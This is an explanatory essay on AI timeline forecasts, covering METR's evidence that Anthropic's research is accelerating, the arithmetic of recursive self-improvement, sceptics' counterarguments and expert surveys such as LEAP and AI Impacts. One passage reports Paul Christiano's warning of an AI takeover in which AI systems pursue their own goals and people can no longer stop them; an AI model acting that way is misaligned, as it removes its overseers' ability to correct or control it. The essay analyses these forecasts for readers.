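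tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian news report from January 2026, gives 2034 as the date for a different event, superintelligence, and puts Kokotajlo's own rough figure at around 2030. His actual delay was therefore about two years. By October he had reversed much of it, and his median for a superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028.

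Alexander's personal forecast shows how easily this mistake happens. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That puts 25% on the first year and a half or so, but less than 4% a year on the next seven years. His most likely year is therefore probably 2027, while his median is 2034. A reporter who treated the two as the same measure would wrongly report a seven-year delay, even though his forecast had not changed.

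### Christiano and the people near him

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT possible. He recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but speaks here only for himself. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano's wording in the conversation was looser. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce systems much better than humans at almost everything.

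Separately from that capability forecast, Christiano (2026) warns about losing control of AI. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of three public lectures, he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with some of that risk in the next six to 12 months. In a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he expects some restraint.

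Christiano also acknowledges that all these numbers are subjective opinions, with no quantitative model or class of similar past events to support them, which makes them hard to check. His 1 in 3 is slightly below the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for roughly the same period, although headlines made him sound more alarmed.

Several other people predict similar dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects AI to match the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both Christiano and Erdil,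 expects the same by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes these people as part of a small circle whose premises others still contest. Even within that circle, the consensus is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

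### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most of the November revisions depend on one report about one company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that they looked at test scores for every model Anthropic had built and found that scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. Three of those models were internal and outperformed anything the public had seen. Mowshowitz accepts that, without those three, the scores could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

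METR's researchers then looked for the cause of the acceleration and ruled out greater computing power for training. They thought extra staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of these could explain why it lasted. They based their guess of 80% for AI on this process of elimination and on evidence they could not publish.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author who doubts the fast forecasts, accepts that Anthropic sped up. But he points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some of the rise came from Anthropic catching up after being behind. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion, and outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning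 behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones.

The best reply to Naam is that METR's finding should not have been so surprising. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. But both estimates rest on Anthropic's data, so they support each other less than independent measurements would. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic's models are improving faster on tasks that are easy to measure. It is much less certain how much of this is due to AI, and the November forecasts depend on that share.

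### Would a speed-up feed on itself?

A single speed-up, even a large one, does not produce an intelligence explosion. Better AI has to make the next improvement arrive sooner, and the one after that sooner still. Two things pull against each other here. Each generation of models gets more research done per month, but further improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If a new generation multiplies the rate of research by $r$, and the next equally large improvement takes $d$ times as much research, then the waiting time changes from $T_n$ to

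$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{d}{r}$$

Suppose each generation doubles the rate of research ($r = 2$) and each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last ($d = 1.5$). If the first generation takes 12 months, the next takes nine and the one after that just under seven. In this model, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. In reality something would have to stop the process, and people disagree about how far it would get first. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the last, the generations take 12, 18 and then 27 months. AI would still speed up research compared with a world without it, but there would be no explosion.

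Nobody has measured $d$ or $r$ well, mainly because research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. A million automated researchers sharing one set of chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own forecast. AI companies have never had far more talent than computing power, and he thinks self-improvement could stall or "go vertical" when they do.

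Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that computing costs are likely to slow AI progress. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could scale up this training cheaply while it was a small part of their budget. Once it costs as much as the rest of the training, another tenfold increase makes the total training cost 5.5 times as large. Models that reason for longer before they answer have a similar problem, because the extra computing adds to the cost of every use.

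The hardware researcher Tim Dettmers made a related argument and, according to Voss, predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027. Nvidia's Hopper chips were three times as fast as the previous generation but used 1.7 times the power. The Blackwell chips that followed were 2.5 times as fast as Hopper but used 1.7 times the power and twice the chip area. Performance per unit of power therefore rose by about 76% with Hopper and 47% with Blackwell, so improvement slowed but hardly stalled.

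METR's finding about the cause of the acceleration is the best answer to both men. If Anthropic sped up without a larger increase in training compute, its gains came mostly from better methods, which rising hardware costs limit less directly. The answer is incomplete, because finding better methods requires experiments, which also use chips. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year. However, Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR also warned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely by itself. Until it can, the speed at which people work will limit how quickly AI can accelerate its own development.

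### Does success on tidy tasks carry over to untidy work?

Naam's main argument is that benchmarks consist of problems a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is full of unclear instructions, broken tools and results that need interpretation. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often their agents succeed at work inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the agents manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates from benchmark scores are nearly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure.

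Some of this gap comes from how METR times tasks. Its task lengths show how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. If the specialist is ten times as fast, a gap of about a factor of three remains, which a steady exponential trend would close in less than two doublings. Naam knows this, and his more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He says the task length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the forecasters are extrapolating the wrong trend.

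It is too early to say that it will. Four months of data from one company is very little, and researchers tend to give a better agent harder work, which would hold down its success rate even as its abilities improved. OpenAI could test this by giving every new model the same untidy tasks. Agents that can't handle long tasks can still speed up research if people run enough of them on short ones. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with a doubled pace of research at Anthropic, but they are hard to reconcile with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would have to manage whole projects that nobody had tidied up first.

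Naam published this case in November 2026, using the latest data. Other sceptics' arguments are often older than they look. Voss, for example, repeats a 2024 remark by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, that the fashion for language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Since then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral harness and 99.9% with the one OpenAI prefers to cite. Chollet may still be right about general intelligence, but anyone who repeats his remark now has to account for those scores. The gap between the two scores also gives Naam some support, because it shows how much an agent's success can depend on what people build around it.

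Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that language models are unreliable because they lack the common sense that lets a person check a claim against the world. He would combine them with older, rule-based methods. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027, so this sceptical forecast will be settled soon. Voss also quotes him as dismissing claims of imminent AGI as "marketing", and reports that he described GPT-6 Astra's record score of September 2026 as ordinary progress that did not break the trend. Voss got Kokotajlo's forecast wrong, so it would be worth checking Marcus's own words before relying on this account. The claim about the trend is also weaker than it was, because METR saw the pace change in models that the public had not seen.

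Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They produce text one small piece at a time, and any piece can be wrong, so he expects errors to build up over a long task. They also learn about the physical world mostly from descriptions. He would rather train systems to predict what happens in video and other sensory data. The argument about errors assumes that a system can't detect its mistakes, but a coding agent can run its program and try again if it fails. His point about the physical world is stronger, but it applies more to robots than to an agent that does research on a computer.

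Patel agrees with part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel replies that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this makes them less productive. He still expects superintelligence by 2030. These views are consistent if AI research suits AI unusually well. It may well do so, since most of the work happens on computers and a test score often shows quickly whether an idea worked. But Naam's figures of nine and 16 minutes come from inside AI companies, so they are evidence about exactly this job.

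Erdil's predictions for 2027 will help show who is right. He thinks AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are optimistic for somebody whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. If both come true and agents still can't run a research project alone, the difficulty probably lies in judgement rather than perception or movement.

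### How long does it take before people use it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish new methods from the products built with them and from the adoption of those products. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new tool, and they move slowest where mistakes are dangerous. An agent that handles 95% of insurance claims correctly might do impressively on a test, but an insurer would still have to find the 5% it got wrong.

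Much of this is compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher would need only one customer, the company that built it, which would have strong reasons to adopt it immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is far stronger against the forecasts' later steps. In the *AI 2027* scenario, most of the economy is automated by about 2029, which would require hospitals, courts and builders to change in two years. A superintelligent system might well speed up its own adoption, but it would still have to deal with regulators and customers who don't want it.

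Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is unusual in giving numbers for both stages. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. For half of knowledge work to be automated by the end of 2030, AGI would have to arrive by about the end of 2027, and the gap would have to be under three years. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by then, so if the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. His views probably imply a somewhat higher figure, because AI that arrives early through self-improvement would also spread fast. He wrote this five months before METR's report, but even doubling his chance of early AGI would only raise the 6% to about 12%.

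## What do surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms expect by 2030?

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Alexander published their own forecasts, and people with strong views about AI are probably more likely to do that. Surveys can also reach researchers who would not write a forecast unless asked. The most detailed survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its median expert expects AI to handle a full day's software task by 2030 with fairly good reliability, but does not expect AGI until around 2050. Dates from other surveys and platforms range from 2028 to 2098, largely because their organisers asked about different events.

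### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. At launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they looked for people a policymaker would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

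Most earlier surveys went to researchers who had published conference papers, and any payment they received did not depend on accuracy. LEAP's members get written resolution criteria and earn more for accurate answers. They also take the work fairly seriously, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. But the institute can only reward accuracy once a question resolves, so the payments probably do little to improve a forecast for 2050.

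Only 280 of the approximately 4,000 experts on the institute's lists, or 7%, had completed a survey. Among people from industry, 57 of 1,640 had, or 3.5%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the experts they had originally targeted, and their main conclusions did not change. That is reassuring, but reweighting corrects only for traits that the researchers can observe. If the people busiest with frontier AI expect faster progress and also ignore surveys, reweighting won't correct for that.

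In 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who responded can't explain the rise, as it could in a survey that draws a new sample each time.

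### Agents and work in 2030

LEAP's most direct question about agents uses METR's time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public.

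The experts' date implies a sharp slowdown. In the same survey, they expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the 1.2 further doublings needed to reach eight hours would be complete around September 2027. If reaching eight hours takes until 2030, each doubling would take nearly two and a half years or more. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months per doubling.

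Some experts may expect progress to slow that much, but it seems more likely that many of them answered the two questions without checking one against the other. The medians may also come from different people, so each expert's own answers could still be consistent. Even so, 2030 looks late for this milestone given the panel's own figures, especially since METR measured a horizon of just over three hours before the survey closed.

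The panel's main deployment forecast, the median of experts' answers in 2025, is that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The public's median was 10%. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or lower. The outcome will be judged using a later edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, or a similar study if an expert panel chooses one.

Respondents saw a starting figure of 2%, which was probably too low. A later version of the source put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Someone who expected ninefold growth would have answered 18% when starting from 2%, but 37% when starting from 4.1%. The 18% forecast may therefore be too low because of the starting figure rather than the experts' views of AI, though nobody knows how many of them reasoned this way.

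The figure is also a poor measure of agent use. An hour counts as assisted whether the worker asks a chatbot to polish an email or supervises ten agents. If an agent finishes a task overnight while nobody is working, there may be no work hour to count. Agents could therefore take over a lot of work while the official share hardly changes.

A small play-money prediction market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, uses LEAP's wording for an earlier year. Its prices imply a median just under 10%, close to the 8% from LEAP's experts, but the market's page displays the experts' forecast, so the traders may have started from it.

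In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were 2032 for experts, 2031 for the public and 2033 for superforecasters. In every group, the median probability of this happening by the end of 2027 was 5%. Companies that small could reach such a value if agents did the work of a large staff, or if investors were very optimistic about them.

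The institute also asked about junior hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but only about 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040, though only some respondents blamed AI. In an earlier round, the median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. The experts seem to expect weaker hiring but not a collapse in office work.

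### Disagreement and doubt

A median can hide two kinds of uncertainty. Experts disagree with one another, and each of them is also unsure. Across all the questions that let panelists express a range, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast for 49%. The calculation adds two variances (average squared distances from the mean):

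$$\text{Total variance} = \text{average variance within experts} + \text{variance between experts' means}$$

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 5² = 25. Each mean is also five points from their average of 15%, which adds another 25. The total variance is 50, for a standard deviation of about seven points. A reader who used either expert's range alone would understate the uncertainty by nearly a third.

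The same distinction applies to quartiles. The 9% figure for work hours is the lower quartile of the typical expert's forecast, so this expert sees a 25% chance that the result will be 9% or less. The figure does not mean that a quarter of the experts predicted 9% or less.

### AGI around 2050

In the spring 2026 survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition is very demanding, because agents that could do nearly all office work but fell short in one profession would not qualify.

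The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system existed. On the assumption that this would happen, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

Headlines that report "AGI by 2050" usually leave out the first step. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050, reaching 50% around 2057. The chance by 2039 is 0.8 × 25% = 20%, so the chance by 2030 must be lower still. Amodei called "powerful AI" likely by mid-2028 if the scaling laws hold. His definition is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, so he and the panel's median expert disagree about more than definitions.

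The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. LEAP's AGI question doesn't, so a panelist who expects governments to intervene should already have given a later date. In its next survey, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though what they want may be quite different from what they expect.

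### The 23% that was not a probability

Murphy and colleagues incorrectly reported in the first version of their paper, released in November 2025, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

The institute asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. This is an expected share of the votes, which is different from the probability that "rapid" will win. For example, a candidate who is sure to get about 53% of the vote in a two-way race is almost certain to win. The institute never asked for the probability of winning.

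To see what the 23% could mean, let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress. Let $a$ be the share of the panel that she thinks would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share she should expect is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b$$

The institute scored answers by their squared error, so $s$ is also the answer that should earn her the best score on average. Three experts with very different beliefs could all arrive at it:

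| Chance of rapid progress ($p$) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens ($a$) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't ($b$) | Expected share ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 35% | 60% | 3% | 23% |

The published sentence was correct only for the expert in the second row, who expects the whole panel to judge correctly and therefore vote the same way. The first expert thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of her colleagues to vote that it happened even if it didn't. The third thinks the probability of rapid progress is much higher than 23% but doubts that all her colleagues would recognise it.

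Nobody can work backwards from the answers, because the institute didn't ask for $a$ or $b$. Some respondents probably also misread the question. It was about three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had given his own probability instead of a share of the panel. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to at least two different questions.

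After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the paper by early December 2025. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question but is of little use for judging how likely rapid progress is.

The institute asked about votes because no statistical agency will announce whether AI progress was "rapid", whereas the institute can count its panelists' votes and reward those who predicted them well. The 2026 AGI question also relies on the panel's opinion, but it is better designed because it asks for the probability that more than half will agree. That either happens or doesn't, so the answer is a proper probability. It is still a forecast about the panel as well as about AI, so someone who expects her colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later year.

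The scenarios also had no option for respondents who expected almost no progress. The slow scenario, which got 28%, had AI completing about half of freelance software jobs of around eight hours and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes, though the original paper described it as a plateau close to current levels. "Slow" therefore covered both stagnation and a good deal of improvement. Some panelists, however, thought AI had already reached that scenario. These problems don't affect LEAP's forecasts of work hours or time horizons, which come from separate questions.

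### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, though the respondents had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them.

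One question concerned high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. Their earlier estimates were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the date for occupations should be the same or earlier, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job too.

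Differences in the definitions may explain part of the gap, but AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. Perhaps people who read "tasks" think of things they do at a computer, while people who read "occupations" picture a nurse or a judge and wonder whether anybody would accept a machine in the role. If so, their answers about occupations would reflect expected adoption as well as capability. A newspaper could truthfully report either date as what AI researchers expect, and readers would get very different impressions. The shift toward earlier dates is more robust than the dates themselves, since the occupations date also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and then 2098.

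Wording had an even larger effect in 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% by 2100. When they had to answer as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. Very small probabilities are unusually hard to express, so wording should matter much less when the answer is near 50%, though the gap between tasks and occupations shows that it can still matter a great deal.

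It isn't clear whether the AI Impacts sample is biased toward early or late dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can do. But researchers at frontier companies, who might well give earlier dates, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. A more definite weakness is that the respondents had not yet seen Claude Code or the other coding agents that became popular in 2025, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers think now.

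The 2023 round included some questions closer to the work of agents. The researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model by further training). They also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 if nothing disrupted scientific work.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in March 2025 that asked about methods instead of dates. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI by 2035 if she also expected somebody to invent a better approach, though people often quote the result as evidence that AGI is far away. The meaning of "current" is also unclear. Training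 models to reason by reinforcement learning was new when the survey appeared, and some respondents may not have counted it as a current approach.

### Economists and forecasting platforms

Economists might be better placed than computer scientists to predict how agents will affect growth and jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) worked with researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and three universities to survey 69 leading economists. They compared the economists with 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

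The researchers asked separately how far AI would progress and how that progress would affect growth, productivity, labour-force participation and inequality. This makes the survey unusually useful for separating capability from deployment. Suppose two economists both predict ordinary growth in 2030, one because she thinks agents will remain unreliable, and the other because he thinks agents will be excellent but companies will take decades to adopt them. A single question about growth would hide their disagreement. If excellent agents appeared in 2028, only the first economist would have a reason to change her mind.

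Metaculus is a website where anyone can register to make forecasts and revise them as news arrives. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the first "general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

Both dates are far earlier than LEAP's, but the requirements are also much easier. A weakly general system has to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play an old Atari game. A general system has to pass a longer Turing test, answer exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from its parts. Today's models already do well on similar exam questions. The model car may be what delays the second date, since in late 2025 Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. An agent that works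 only on a computer could become extremely capable before then without ever meeting the definition of a general system. It could also meet nearly all the requirements and still be unable to replace a good accountant.

### Which answers belong together?

The answers in this table are comparable only within the same row. The dates are medians, and LEAP's year for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The table omits the AAAI result and LEAP's 23% because neither includes a date.

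| Question | Type | Who answered, when, and what they said |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? | Capability | LEAP, April–May 2026: experts 2030; superforecasters 2028; public 2037 |
| When will most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists? | Capability | LEAP, April–May 2026: experts 2050; superforecasters 2047 |
| When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Capability | AI Impacts, AI researchers: 2047 (asked in 2023); 2042 (asked in December 2024) |
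| When will machines be able to automate every occupation? | Capability | AI Impacts, AI researchers: 2116 (asked in 2023); 2098 (asked in December 2024) |
| When will the first "weakly general" AI appear? | Capability | Metaculus, July 2026: August 2028 |
| When will the first "general AI system" appear? | Capability | Metaculus, July 2026: October 2032 |
| What share of US work hours will generative AI assist in 2027? | Deployment | LEAP experts, 2025: 8%; play-money market: just under 10% |
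| What share of US work hours will generative AI assist in 2030? | Deployment | LEAP, 2025: experts 18%; public 10% |
| When will three companies with five or fewer staff each be worth $10 billion? | Deployment | LEAP, November–December 2025: experts 2032; superforecasters 2033; public 2031 |

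## How do forecasters get from measured trends to a date?

Most forecasters who give a date for capable agents start with a measure that has grown at a steady rate, usually METR's time horizon. They decide what level would count as success, work out when the trend will reach it, and adjust the date if they expect growth to speed up or slow down. By this method, agents would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in late 2026 or early 2027, well before the 2030 date from LEAP's median expert. The arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs.

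### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects software and research tasks and times skilled people on them. The shortest take a second and the longest about 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

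Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. Both horizons refer to human working time, so an agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 of the models (METR, 2026). GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to 3.6 minutes. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper, so the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for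 models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Some of the faster pace that forecasters now quote therefore comes from the change in tasks.

The measurements are weakest for the best models. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

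### From a doubling time to a date

If $D$ is the doubling time in months, the wait until the horizon reaches a target is

$$\text{months} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

In May 2026, METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 1.37 doublings (a 2.58-fold increase), and reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 5.75 doublings (a 54-fold increase). The dates below are calculated from early May 2026.

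| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 80% success on month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | September 2026 | October 2027 |
| 4 months | Anthropic, recent models | October 2026 | April 2028 |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | November 2026 | May 2028 |
| 7 months | METR, models since 2019 | February 2027 | September 2029 |

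METR calculated its doubling times for the 50% horizon, so applying them to the 80% horizon assumes that both grow at the same rate. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole method, accepts that the two rates have been similar.

The long trend includes more years, but its first models were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which nobody used as agents. The trend since 2024 describes current systems better, but it covers few models and a period when companies were scaling up a new kind of training. A blog post that shares Epoch AI's title, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post also reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, became about twice as fast in early 2024. It still includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months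 by the end of 2026. Four months seems a reasonable central figure if April 2028 is treated as an approximate date.

The starting value matters much less. Using Naam's estimate of four hours for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon brings the dates forward by only five to 11 weeks. Changing what counts as an hour of work has a larger effect. If a specialist who knows the project is ten times as fast as the people METR timed, the horizon in specialist hours is a tenth as long and needs another 3.3 doublings. The forecast date for month-long tasks then moves to May 2029 with a four-month doubling time and August 2031 with a seven-month one.

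By December 2026, three of the table's four dates for eight-hour tasks had passed. Naam reports that people who convert capability-index scores into time horizons get nearly nine hours at 80% success for the autumn's best models, so the trend may well have held. But a time horizon converted from other benchmark results is much weaker evidence than running a model on long tasks.

### What the success rate hides

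If an agent had the same small chance of ruining its work in every minute, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ would be $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon would be $0.693/\lambda$ and the 80% horizon $0.223/\lambda$, so the 80% horizon would always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

METR's results do not fit a constant failure rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore failed about a fifth of half-hour tasks but finished about half of those ten times as long. Length must be a rough guide to difficulty, because some short tasks contain a step the model can't do and some long tasks consist entirely of steps it can.

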